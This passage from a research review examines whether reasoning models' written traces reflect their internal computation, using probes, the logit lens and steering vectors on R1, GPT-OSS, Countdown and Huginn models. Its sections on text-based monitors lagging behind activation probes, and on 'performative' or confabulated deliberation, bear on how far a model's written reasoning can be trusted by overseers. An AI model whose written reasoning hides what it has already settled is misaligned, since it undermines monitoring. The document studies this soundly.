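The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, and the probe did better than chance even while the model was still processing the question. The monitor matched them only later. On GPQA, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

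Boppana and colleagues summarize this with a gap measure, which compares how fast two methods improve as the trace goes on:

gap = | slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the monitor's accuracy |

The gap is the slope of the monitor's accuracy minus the slope of the probe's, with each slope averaged over segments of 5 percent of the trace. If the probe's accuracy rises from 85 to 95 percent over a whole trace and the monitor's rises from 35 to 95 percent, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, and the gap is 0.50. A large gap means that the text gradually reveals an answer that the activations contained early on.

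| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The measure ignores any constant lead. If the probe rose from 30 to 70 percent and the monitor from 20 to 60 percent, the gap would be zero even though the probe was always 10 points ahead. R1's 0.012 therefore means that its text and activations gained information at about the same rate, but they may not have always agreed. GPT-OSS shows a smaller contrast between the benchmarks. Its probe, trained on MMLU, reached only 51 percent accuracy on GPQA, but forced answering, which doesn't use the probe, gave a similar gap.

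Difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU analysis on four smaller models distilled from R1. The probe was accurate almost immediately in R1, but in the 1.5-billion-parameter model it started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model may have to work out an answer that R1 can recall from memory.

An answer that a probe can predict early can still change. The probe stayed at or above 90 percent confidence from beginning to end in only 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU. In one of the other traces, the question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, but the line used Python 2 syntax. As R1 went through the options, the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90 percent. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Stopping when the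 probe reached 90 percent would have left B, the wrong answer, in place.

Such reversals seem to be rare on easy questions. When the researchers took the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95 percent, they kept 97 percent of R1's original accuracy on MMLU and used 68 percent fewer tokens. On GPQA, which has harder questions, a threshold of 80 percent kept the same share of accuracy and halved the number of tokens. Much of the later text therefore added little to accuracy even on GPQA, although the model's answer took longer to form.

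### Whether backtracking marks a change of answer

If a model writes "wait" out of habit, it should write the word just as often when it is already sure of its answer. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark three kinds of turning point: backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. They then split the traces into those where the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or higher throughout and all the others. The table gives turning points per 1,000 steps on MMLU.

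| Turning point | R1, confident throughout | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, confident throughout | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 15 | 33 | 43 | 68 |
| Realization | 4 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| All three | 20 | 45 | 53 | 96 |

A twofold difference in rate is much weaker than the abstract's claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. R1's overall rate of 38 per 1,000 steps implies that roughly 15 percent of its turning points came in traces where the probe was confident throughout. The other traces need not contain a large shift either, since the probe may have been unsure.

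The figures still count against these phrases being purely a verbal habit, because a pure habit would not become half as frequent when the model was sure. But Gemini had instructions to mark only genuine changes of course, so it probably left out many of the empty uses of "wait" that a habit would produce. Confident traces also tend to come from easier questions, where there is less to reconsider.

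Evidence is inconsistent on whether turning points coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. A shift here means a change of at least 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability between two steps. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the 10 steps after a shift as in stretches without one, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA. Shifts were hardly more likely after a turning point on either benchmark.

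The results for GPT-OSS were different. In its MMLU traces, a reconsideration followed 59 percent of shifts and appeared in 35 percent of the windows without a shift, but on GPQA turning points were more common without a shift. The main text reports that its turning points also tended to come before shifts, as would be expected if its written doubts affected its answer. Changing the window or the threshold changed the results substantially, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that no simple pattern holds. Whole responses with more backtracking are less settled internally, but the data don't show that a particular "wait" marks the moment when the answer changed.

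### Agreement in timing across nine models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, reported a more general mismatch. They tested nine open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. They estimated the probability of the correct answer, *p*_ans, using the logit lens instead of a trained probe. The logit lens passes the model's internal activations through its output stage, as though the model had to choose its next token from them.

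At every step, Li and colleagues recorded whether *p*_ans was above 0.3 and whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The two matched on 61.9 percent of steps. Among 168,302 mismatches, 58.0 percent were what they call confabulated steps, which they describe as deliberation that continues after the model has committed to an answer. The next largest category, at 19.9 percent, was a large jump in *p*_ans that the text did not reflect.

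A mismatched step counts as confabulated if *p*_ans changes by less than 0.02 from the adjacent step. Li and colleagues checked 314 traces containing 1,704 such steps and found that the committed answer never changed during any of them. They argue that real checking would sometimes have led to a revision. But their result follows largely from the definition, because a step that revised the answer would have moved *p*_ans by more than 0.02 and would not have been in the sample. Smaller changes could add up to a revision, but if *p*_ans starts at 0.85, it needs at least 18 consecutive steps of such changes to fall below 0.5, and these traces averaged between five and six. Their finding that 90 percent of the steps changed *p*_ans by less than 0.001 does add evidence, because the definition allowed changes twenty times as large.

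The definition also doesn't require *p*_ans to be high. If the correct answer appears in the text while *p*_ans stays low, every later step is a mismatch without change and counts as confabulated. One of the paper's examples shows how easily this could happen. Qwen2.5-14B used an inequality to show that an expression is at least 16, so the answer was already in the text, but the logit lens gave a *p*_ans of 0.00 at that step. It rose to 1.00 only when the model wrote that the minimum value is therefore 16.

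Li and colleagues estimate that 85.4 percent of confabulated steps came from traces in which *p*_ans did not settle two or more steps before the text gave the answer. They take this to mean that confabulation is separate from settling early, but it seems at least as likely that many of these steps did not follow a commitment at all. Gemma 3 27B is an extreme case, because its design compresses output probabilities, and all 5,880 of its mismatches were classed as confabulated. Without Gemma, the share is still 56.5 percent.

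The measure is also limited because *p*_ans tracks the probability of the correct answer, whereas Boppana and colleagues' probe predicts the model's own answer. Suppose a model settles on a wrong option at once and then deliberates for thirty steps without mentioning the right one. The probability of the correct answer stays low throughout, so the measure records perfect agreement, even though this is the behavior the study was designed to detect. Such cases probably don't dominate the average, because agreement was higher on correctly answered questions in the two models for which the researchers report a comparison. They could still matter on benchmarks where a model is usually wrong.

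### Cutting and replacing the late steps

Interventions give better evidence that some of this text is unnecessary. Li and colleagues cut traces at a confabulated step and made the model answer. Over 2,088 traces, accuracy was 2.8 points higher than when they cut one or two steps away, and 7.8 points higher than when they cut at a random step. The comparison is biased toward their conclusion because they chose the confabulated step with the highest *p*_ans, where the model was most likely to answer correctly anyway.

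They also replaced the text of the confabulated step with text from a different trace, leaving the rest of the trace intact. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a neighboring step lowered it by 2.0 points, and replacing a random step lowered it by 2.1. The confabulated steps therefore mattered less than others, although no single step mattered much on average.

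Training a model to reason did not consistently widen the mismatch. Three of the nine models were distilled from R1, and each had an undistilled counterpart with the same Qwen2.5 design. Compared with its counterpart, the distilled model's agreement was 10.6 points lower at 32 billion parameters, 5.6 points higher at 14 billion and nearly the same at 7 billion. Confabulated steps made up 37.4 percent of mismatches in the distilled 32-billion-parameter model and 57.6 percent in its counterpart. Models that were not trained on long reasoning traces therefore also continue writing after the answer is available.

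### Whether longer traces mean harder problems

If deliberation is a search, a model should write more when a problem needs more searching. The evidence so far is mixed. The Go-playing models wrote about as much on easy problems as on hard ones. The small maze model wrote longer logs for longer searches, but only on mazes like those it was trained on.

Using the same kind of model, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Performative Thinking?* that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data. They generalize from the maze result to warn against treating long traces in models like R1 as a sign of effort.

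That is a large generalization from a 380-million-parameter model trained only to copy logs, without reinforcement learning. Palod and colleagues attribute its success on familiar kinds of maze to approximate recall, but a model that had learned to carry out the search on one kind of maze would also succeed on mazes of that kind.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested much larger models, including R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, on four puzzles of adjustable size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves. The models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which accuracy collapsed to zero, although they were mostly well below their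 output limits.

Shojaee and colleagues also located every complete solution in Claude's traces, which Anthropic made available. On easy puzzles, Claude often wrote the correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, it wrote wrong solutions first and the correct one later. On the hardest, it found no correct solution and often stayed with an early mistake. Boppana and colleagues found the same relationship with difficulty, but here the early answer appears in the text and can be detected without a probe.

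The study attracted rebuttals, mostly about the collapse. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some instances of one puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. The puzzle involves pairs of people crossing in a boat that holds *k*, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the condition for *N* pairs:

*k* ≥ 4 or *N* ≤ 2*k* − 1

Six or more pairs cannot cross in the three-person boat that Apple used for larger instances. The objection is correct, but it does not apply to three pairs with a two-person boat, which has an 11-move solution that Claude also failed to find.

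Lawsen's other main objection concerns output length. A Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so 8 disks need around 2,600 tokens and 13 disks around 82,000, more than the 64,000 that Claude and R1 could use. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before 9 disks, but he suggests that they chose to stop early, and cites outputs in which a model wrote that it was abbreviating to avoid being too long. When he asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one in under 5,000 tokens, though he admits he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The Tower of Hanoi is also a standard programming exercise, so a model could reproduce a program for it without working out the puzzle.

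More usefully, he argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Hanoi requires many moves but almost no choice at each one, while other puzzles have short solutions that are hard to find. A model that wrote less on a bigger Hanoi puzzle may have recognized a pattern and not written it out in full, or it may have given up. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* favors the second explanation. In either case, the length of the output doesn't measure how much the model searched.

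Studies of mathematics and science questions also found an uneven relationship between reasoning length and accuracy. According to *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), models write more on harder questions, but among several attempts at the same question the shorter ones are more often right. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found several AIME problems on which R1's accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. In multiplication, R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits, whatever the length of its trace, and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve digits.

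A working search would also make longer traces wrong more often on the same question. A Countdown model that stops at its first success writes a short trace when it finds a solution early and a long one when it keeps failing. The extra length would then be a result of the model's difficulty, not the cause of its errors. This explanation doesn't cover cases in which a model writes a correct answer and later abandons it, as one did with the capital of Greece.

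More recently, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the mismatch occurs in both directions, with models writing disproportionately long traces for simple problems and too little for complex ones. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on reasoning about what other people believe and found that wrong answers clustered among extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex benchmark. Its analysis of response length left out OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini because OpenAI does not disclose their reasoning, so these patterns may not hold for the leading commercial models.

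### How far difficulty reconciles the two studies

Boppana and colleagues found late text that matched the model's progress on hard questions, while Li and colleagues found widespread mismatch. Question difficulty could explain the difference if Li and colleagues' mismatches came mainly from easy questions. The table shows their agreement scores, averaged over nine models, beside the effect of cutting a trace at a confabulated step instead of a neighboring one.

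| Benchmark | Agreement in timing | Change in accuracy from cutting there (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ProsQA (finding a path through a graph) | 27% | +10.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 52% | +4.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61% | −0.3 |
| PrOntoQA (formal logic) | 68% | −4.5 |
| Logical deduction | 72% | +8.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 75% | +7.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 78% | −0.6 |

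On both measures, the knowledge test and GPQA differ in the direction Boppana and colleagues would predict. Cutting the late text also had no effect on MATH-500, where the model still has to calculate. These results are the strongest reason to think that the studies describe the same phenomenon, and that on easy questions much of the late text makes no difference to the answer.

The agreement scores support the explanation less well. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 scored 0.895 with 7 billion parameters, 0.193 with 14 billion and 0.897 with 32 billion. Neither difficulty nor model size is likely to cause such a swing, so it probably comes from how the measure works on that benchmark. High agreement on GPQA could partly come from models that never favored the correct answer and never wrote it.

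ProsQA is the clearest exception. The five models tested both with and without reasoning scored near zero on it without reasoning and above 94 percent when they could write a trace, which suggests that the writing was essential. Yet agreement was lowest on ProsQA, and in one example *p*_ans exceeded 0.8 at the first step and the model then wrote more than 30 further steps. If the model had settled the answer by that first step, it should have done better when made to answer directly. The first written step may account for most of the gain in accuracy, or the logit lens may respond to the answer word for some other reason.

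Li and colleagues also report that their models gained most from writing where agreement was lowest, with a correlation of −0.42, but the correlation is +0.09 without ProsQA.

Difficulty therefore explains Boppana and colleagues' own contrast and much of what Li and colleagues found by cutting traces, but it does not explain the 61.9 percent agreement or justify treating 58 percent of mismatches as deliberation after the fact. A fairer comparison would use probes trained on the final answers of Li and colleagues' models, right or wrong, and apply them to ProsQA and MATH-500 as well as to recall questions.

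## How models check and turn back internally

Predicting a model's answer from its activations shows when the answer formed, but not whether the model checked it or what made the model go back and try again. To study this, researchers find the parts of the network that seem to produce checking or backtracking, switch them off or strengthen them, and see how the model's output changes.

### The check inside the Countdown model

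The most detailed account is of the small Countdown model Lee and colleagues trained, which ends every attempt with either "this works" or "not" and the target number. Working backward from this verdict, the researchers trained a probe at each layer to tell successful attempts from failed ones, using activations recorded just before the verdict. After the first few layers, the probes were usually more than 90 percent accurate.

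They then selected the 50 MLP units in each layer whose output aligned most closely with the probe's "solved" signal. When active, many of these units make words such as "success", "yes" and "correctly" more likely. Units aligned with the opposite signal do the same for words such as "failed" and "not enough", often in Chinese.

Lee and colleagues next worked forward from the prompt. Each of the model's 36 layers divides its attention among several parallel heads, 576 in all. Whenever an attempt reached the right value, 33 of these heads each put at least a tenth of its attention on the target number in the prompt. Nearly all of the 33 are in the first 22 layers, while the success units are mostly in the second half. Lee and colleagues ranked the 33 heads by how strongly their outputs would activate the success units, then switched them off one at a time in that order. Switching off three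 heads, all in layer 17, was enough to stop verification.

The researchers tested this on 300 puzzles that the model had solved, disabling heads each time the model was due to judge an attempt. The model then wrote "not" after correct attempts and kept trying new ones. In some cases, which they call partial successes of the intervention, the model rejected a correct attempt but accepted it soon afterward.

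| Model | Heads switched off | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown model | 33 of 576 | Fails almost every time |
| Countdown model | 3 of 576 | Fails almost every time |
| Base model, Qwen2.5-3B | The same 33 | Fails almost every time, counting partial cases |
| Base model, Qwen2.5-3B | The same 3 | Fails less often |
| Qwen 14B distilled from R1 | 552 of 1,920 | Mostly partial failure |
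| Qwen 14B distilled from R1 | 351 of 1,920 | Fails almost every time, counting partial cases |

The base model and the distilled model were given five worked examples in the prompt so they would use the same layout. The base model could already check an attempt against the target, and reinforcement learning seems to have concentrated that ability in fewer heads. This fits the wider finding that training mostly strengthens behaviors a base model already has.

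The distilled model's check was much harder to disable. After wrongly rejecting 68 − 11 + 5 for a target of 62, the model wrote, "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." This "Wait" introduced a real correction, so the model must have had another way to compare the two numbers. Switching off 351 heads, 18 percent of the total, could also disrupt much besides the check.

Even in the small model, the three heads are not the whole mechanism. Ranking heads only by their attention to the target gave a set of eight that also stopped verification when switched off, and two other rankings gave sets of 17. When the researchers switched off the success units but left the heads on, "this works" became less probable but was still the model's most probable output.

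### Why the target controls the verdict, and why this is an easy case

Turning off the attention heads that read the target keeps the Countdown model from accepting correct attempts. It therefore meets the most basic requirement for search, that the goal controls when the model stops.

The result for "not" is less clear. The model had solved all 300 puzzles, and without the heads it also wrote "not" after correct attempts. It may write "not" by default unless it detects that the numbers match, which would be sensible when most attempts fail.

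The heads respond to earlier occurrences of the current token, so they should compare the target with the value the model has written, even if that value is wrong. One of Lee and colleagues' printed outputs shows the kind of error this would cause. Asked to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38, the model first tried 87 − 38 − 3, which is 46. It miscalculated the result as 113, so it wrote "not 46" and moved on.

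In the same puzzle, the researchers added the probe's "solved" direction to the activations. The model then wrote that 87 − 38 + 3 is 52, followed by "Yes, we got it!", and submitted that expression. The researchers give only a few such examples, but together with the results from disabling heads, these suggest that the internal signal can make the model declare the puzzle solved even when its written arithmetic shows otherwise.

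Countdown makes such a mechanism easy to learn and find because the prompt contains the number that a correct attempt has to match. Most prompts contain no such number. To check its answer that a hexadecimal number has 19 binary digits, for example, a model has to calculate again by another method or use general knowledge. Lee and colleagues call this prior-based verification, and they only speculate that it uses similar parts of the network.

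### Signals that an answer is right

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for a more general signal of correctness in models that solve ordinary mathematics problems. They studied five models distilled from R1, and QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning. They cut each trace at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the intermediate answer in each piece and mark it right or wrong. They then trained a small probe to predict the mark from the model's last-layer activations.

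A probe's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance is 0.5. For the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUC was 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. For the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was over 0.9 on AIME. The probes were also well calibrated on most benchmarks, so roughly 80 percent of the answers given an 80 percent probability of being right were right.

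The probe found some of this information before the model had written the answer. On MATH, its accuracy was 65 percent a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning and 79 percent at the end. The AUC is better evidence than accuracy, because about 77 percent of the Llama model's intermediate answers were right. A probe that always predicted "right" would therefore have been about 77 percent accurate, but its AUC would have been only 0.5.

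The probes transferred unevenly between subjects. In the Llama model, a probe trained on MATH reached an AUC of 0.83 on GSM8K but 0.63 on the logic puzzles, and one trained on GSM8K reached only 0.56 on the puzzles. A general signal of correctness should work on any subject, so the probes may partly have learned what successful mathematics looks like.

The signal was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no training on long traces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such training strengthens self-verification. But Llama wrote one short solution per problem, so its probe was trained on a different kind of data.

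### Whether the model acts on the signal

A model that fully used this information would stop soon after reaching an answer that its activations indicated was almost certainly right. Zhang and colleagues tested this by ending the distilled Llama model's traces on MATH at the first intermediate answer that the probe rated above a set probability of being correct.

| Rule for stopping | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
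|---|---|---|
| The model decides | 88.6% | None |
| Probe at 0.9 or above | 88.6% | 19% |
| Probe above 0.85 | 88.2% | About 24% |

Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5 percent accuracy, compared with 87.4 percent for the probe at the same token budget. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes whether its answers are right but does not use this information efficiently. The probe does save tokens, but the conclusion assumes that the model could read the signal as the probe does. The researchers trained the probe on thousands of answers labeled right or wrong, and a model without such training might have no way to use the same signal.

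Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* that predicting correctness from activations doesn't show whether the signal has any effect. They add that MATH was public before the models were trained, so the probe may partly detect memorized answers. They also criticize the limit of 10,000 tokens per problem. When they repeated the setup on AIME 2025 with a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, 56.7 percent of traces exceeded that limit.

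Their own experiment avoids both problems by training a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on a harder version of Countdown, with six numbers and a BACK marker for returning to an earlier state. After every move, a program can check whether the target is still reachable. For example, with the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 6 by 75 makes the target unreachable, while multiplying 10 by 50 keeps it reachable, since 500 − 75 = 425.

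Probes on this model predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the trace, but steering with the same information barely helped. In the best results for attention heads, adding a "correct" direction fixed 5 of 256 answers and made 3 or 4 others wrong. Even a direction optimized to make correct answers more likely gave no consistent gain, and steering at more points in the trace mostly made more answers wrong.

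Nwadike and colleagues infer that a model can contain readable information about correctness without having a direction along which steering improves its reasoning. The experiment supports this, but there is little reason to expect a check to improve accuracy, since it signals whether to continue without supplying the right move. Adding a signal for "on the right track" to a solver that has gone wrong should keep it on the wrong branch, much as Lee and colleagues' model accepted 52 when the target was 46. A better measure would be whether the model wrote BACK less often. Nwadike and colleagues report that steering changed the use of BACK, but not consistently, which counts against a single direction controlling reversals in this tiny model.

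### Directions that make a model turn back

Steering has worked better when researchers aimed at the reversal itself. In Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, GPT-4o labeled sentences in the traces of three models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 varied tasks. The researchers calculated a backtracking direction as

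direction = (average activations at backtracking passages) − (average activations over all traces)

where each passage included the token just before it, at which the model might be deciding to turn back. Adding the direction on 50 new tasks made all three models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The researchers measured how often the behavior occurred and not whether the answers improved, so the result shows that something inside the model controls backtracking, but not that the backtracking was useful.

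In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked where that control comes from. They gave the same reasoning traces to the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its base model, and calculated a backtracking direction from each. The most effective directions came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the reversal, usually around the start of the previous sentence. The two models' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated.

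The base model's direction made the distilled model backtrack about as effectively as the distilled model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represented something relevant, though they don't know what, and that fine-tuning connected it to backtracking. The direction does not directly raise the probability of words like "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract that makes backtracking appropriate, such as doubt about the current approach.

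Two of their results limit the claim. The direction was present in much of the text and did not reliably predict reversals, so it is at most one of several influences. The researchers also measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", and this measure became less accurate as they steered harder. GPT-4o classified 63 percent of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, but only 48 percent at the strongest setting. When the researchers judged such sentences themselves, they counted about 83 percent as backtracking. Strong steering may therefore produce some extra uses of "wait" without a change of approach, along with genuine reversals.

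### When to turn back

If a base model already has the abilities that backtracking requires, training may mainly have to teach it when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building hybrids from nine pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained to reason. An automatic method sorted the trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or changing approach. For each kind, the researchers found a steering direction that made the base model produce such sentences.

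In the hybrid, the base model writes the text. Wherever the trained model would have chosen a different next token, its activations determine which kind of step is due, and the program steers the base model toward that kind. The result is the share of the trained model's advantage that the hybrid recovers:

share recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (trained accuracy − base accuracy)

Recovery is the share of the gap between the base model's score and the trained model's score that the hybrid closes. If the base model scores 40 percent, the trained model 80 and the hybrid 70, the hybrid recovers 75 percent. On three sets of mathematics problems, hybrids recovered about 76 percent on average for four models trained by reinforcement learning, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and 11 percent for four models distilled from R1. The figure was about 20 percent for QwQ-32B, which had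 learned from example traces before reinforcement learning. Steering affected only 5 to 12 percent of tokens in the pairs whose trained model came from reinforcement learning.

Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it could already carry out, while distillation teaches it new ways to carry them out. This would explain why Ward and colleagues could not make the base Llama model backtrack. They used one of the two smallest distilled pairs, for which the hybrids recovered almost nothing.

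The 76 percent probably overstates how much the base models could do, because the trained model processes the whole text and marks every token where it would have written something else. Some of those tokens are places where the base model was about to make a mistake on the particular problem, so marking them helps more than a general sense of when to check would. The small number of directions limits how much information can reach the base model this way, but doesn't reduce it to zero.

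### Confidence and the choice to continue

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, connect the decision to turn back with how sure the model is. They examined three larger open models, each with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and general knowledge, and marked every sentence in which a model arrived at an answer and could have stopped. The models arrived at an answer about eight times per trace, but about 87 percent of traces contained only one distinct answer, so most of the reversals after an answer were rechecks that changed nothing.

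At each such sentence, the researchers inserted the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the model's expected rating from the probabilities of the digits. They then computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings. Adding or subtracting this direction at the end of an answer sentence changed the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or similar.

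| Model | Change in that probability with less confidence | With more confidence | Correlation between internal confidence and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | +0.36 | −0.22 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.42 | −0.22 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | +0.40 | −0.34 | 0.00 |

These effects are large, and the researchers built the direction behind them from confidence ratings, without any examples of backtracking. A direction built from the difference between final answers and earlier ones changed the chance of backtracking about as much, but had little effect on the ratings. The two directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.03. So a single internal mechanism does not seem to control both how confident the models say they are and when the trace stops.

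Steering the models toward confidence from an intermediate answer to the end of the trace made them write about 1,300 fewer tokens and state an answer about four fewer times, with little loss of accuracy. Steering them away from confidence over the same span added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five more answers. Steering toward confidence from the first token shortened traces by 8 to 20 percent but lowered Olmo's accuracy on AIME from 80.8 to 75.8 percent. Most of that loss disappeared when steering began only after 5,000 tokens, so some of the early doubts were evidently useful.

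Cheng and colleagues also compared steering the internal signal with adding confident wording. Replacing an answer sentence with one that expressed confidence changed the chance of a backtracking word by between +1 and −6 percent relative to the starting level, while steering at the same point lowered it by 48 to 71 percent. Adding a confident sentence after the original one was more effective than replacing it, and ended more traces within the next 128 tokens than steering did. So wording has some influence, but whether a model writes "Wait" after an answer depends heavily on an internal state that the answer sentence may not show.

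The last column of the table comes from traces without steering. In the two models that had RLVR, higher internal confidence was associated with stopping, while in the distilled model the two were unrelated. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may strengthen the link, and propose tracking it through training. The comparison includes only one distilled model, so the difference could have other causes. Some traces also end because the model has spent a long time on the problem, not because it is confident, and it then describes its answer as uncertain. The researchers caution that a direction that can control backtracking under steering may not be what normally controls it.

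### Reversals without words

All of these models write text, so the tendency to turn back is hard to separate from the tendency to write "wait". *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* separates them by studying Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can deliberate without producing tokens. Huginn passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly. Its developers trained it to answer after varying numbers of passes, so researchers can read the answer it would give after each one.

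The test consisted of 260 four-choice questions, each asked with the options in 25 different orders and 30 passes per attempt. A reversal occurred when one option led for at least three passes in a row, then another led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32 percent of cases. For example, when asked how starfish are classified, the model first favored "fish", then switched to "echinoderm".

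In 72 percent of reversals, the model abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. It abandoned the second closest in 22 percent and the least similar in 6 percent. These three wrong answers account for all the reversals, so the chance rate is probably one in three rather than the paper's 25 percent, but 72 percent is far above both. The new answer was correct in 52 percent of reversals, compared with the third expected if the model had switched at random to one of the other three options.

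Cases with a reversal were 34 percent more accurate than the others. The new answer is also the final one, so accuracy after a reversal was 52 percent. If the 34 percent is a relative difference, the other cases were right about 39 percent of the time. This comparison is a poor measure of what reversing achieves, because the model may reverse on different kinds of questions. It is better to compare the final answer with the model's own earlier choice. If the three shares cover every reversal, the earlier choice was always wrong, so each reversal either fixed an error or replaced one wrong answer with another.

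The model's deliberation also depended on difficulty. Its probabilities took 54 percent more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when those options were obviously unrelated to the question. When none of the options was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 passes. The questions were the same in each version, so their subject or wording cannot explain the differences.

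These results come from one small model and a purpose-written test set, but they show that a model can abandon a leading answer for a better one without any phrase that signals the change. They do not show that a written "wait" marks such a change, and in the larger models that Boppana and colleagues probed, the word and the change coincided only loosely.

Huginn's reversals are also simpler than classical backtracking, because the question listed all the options and Huginn only had to change which one it ranked highest. That change could happen without any search through a sequence of steps if early passes respond to similarity of meaning and later ones bring in more knowledge. In a Countdown puzzle with four numbers, a solver that gives up on 30 + 4 must also recover the original numbers and choose another first move. A written trace keeps those numbers available.
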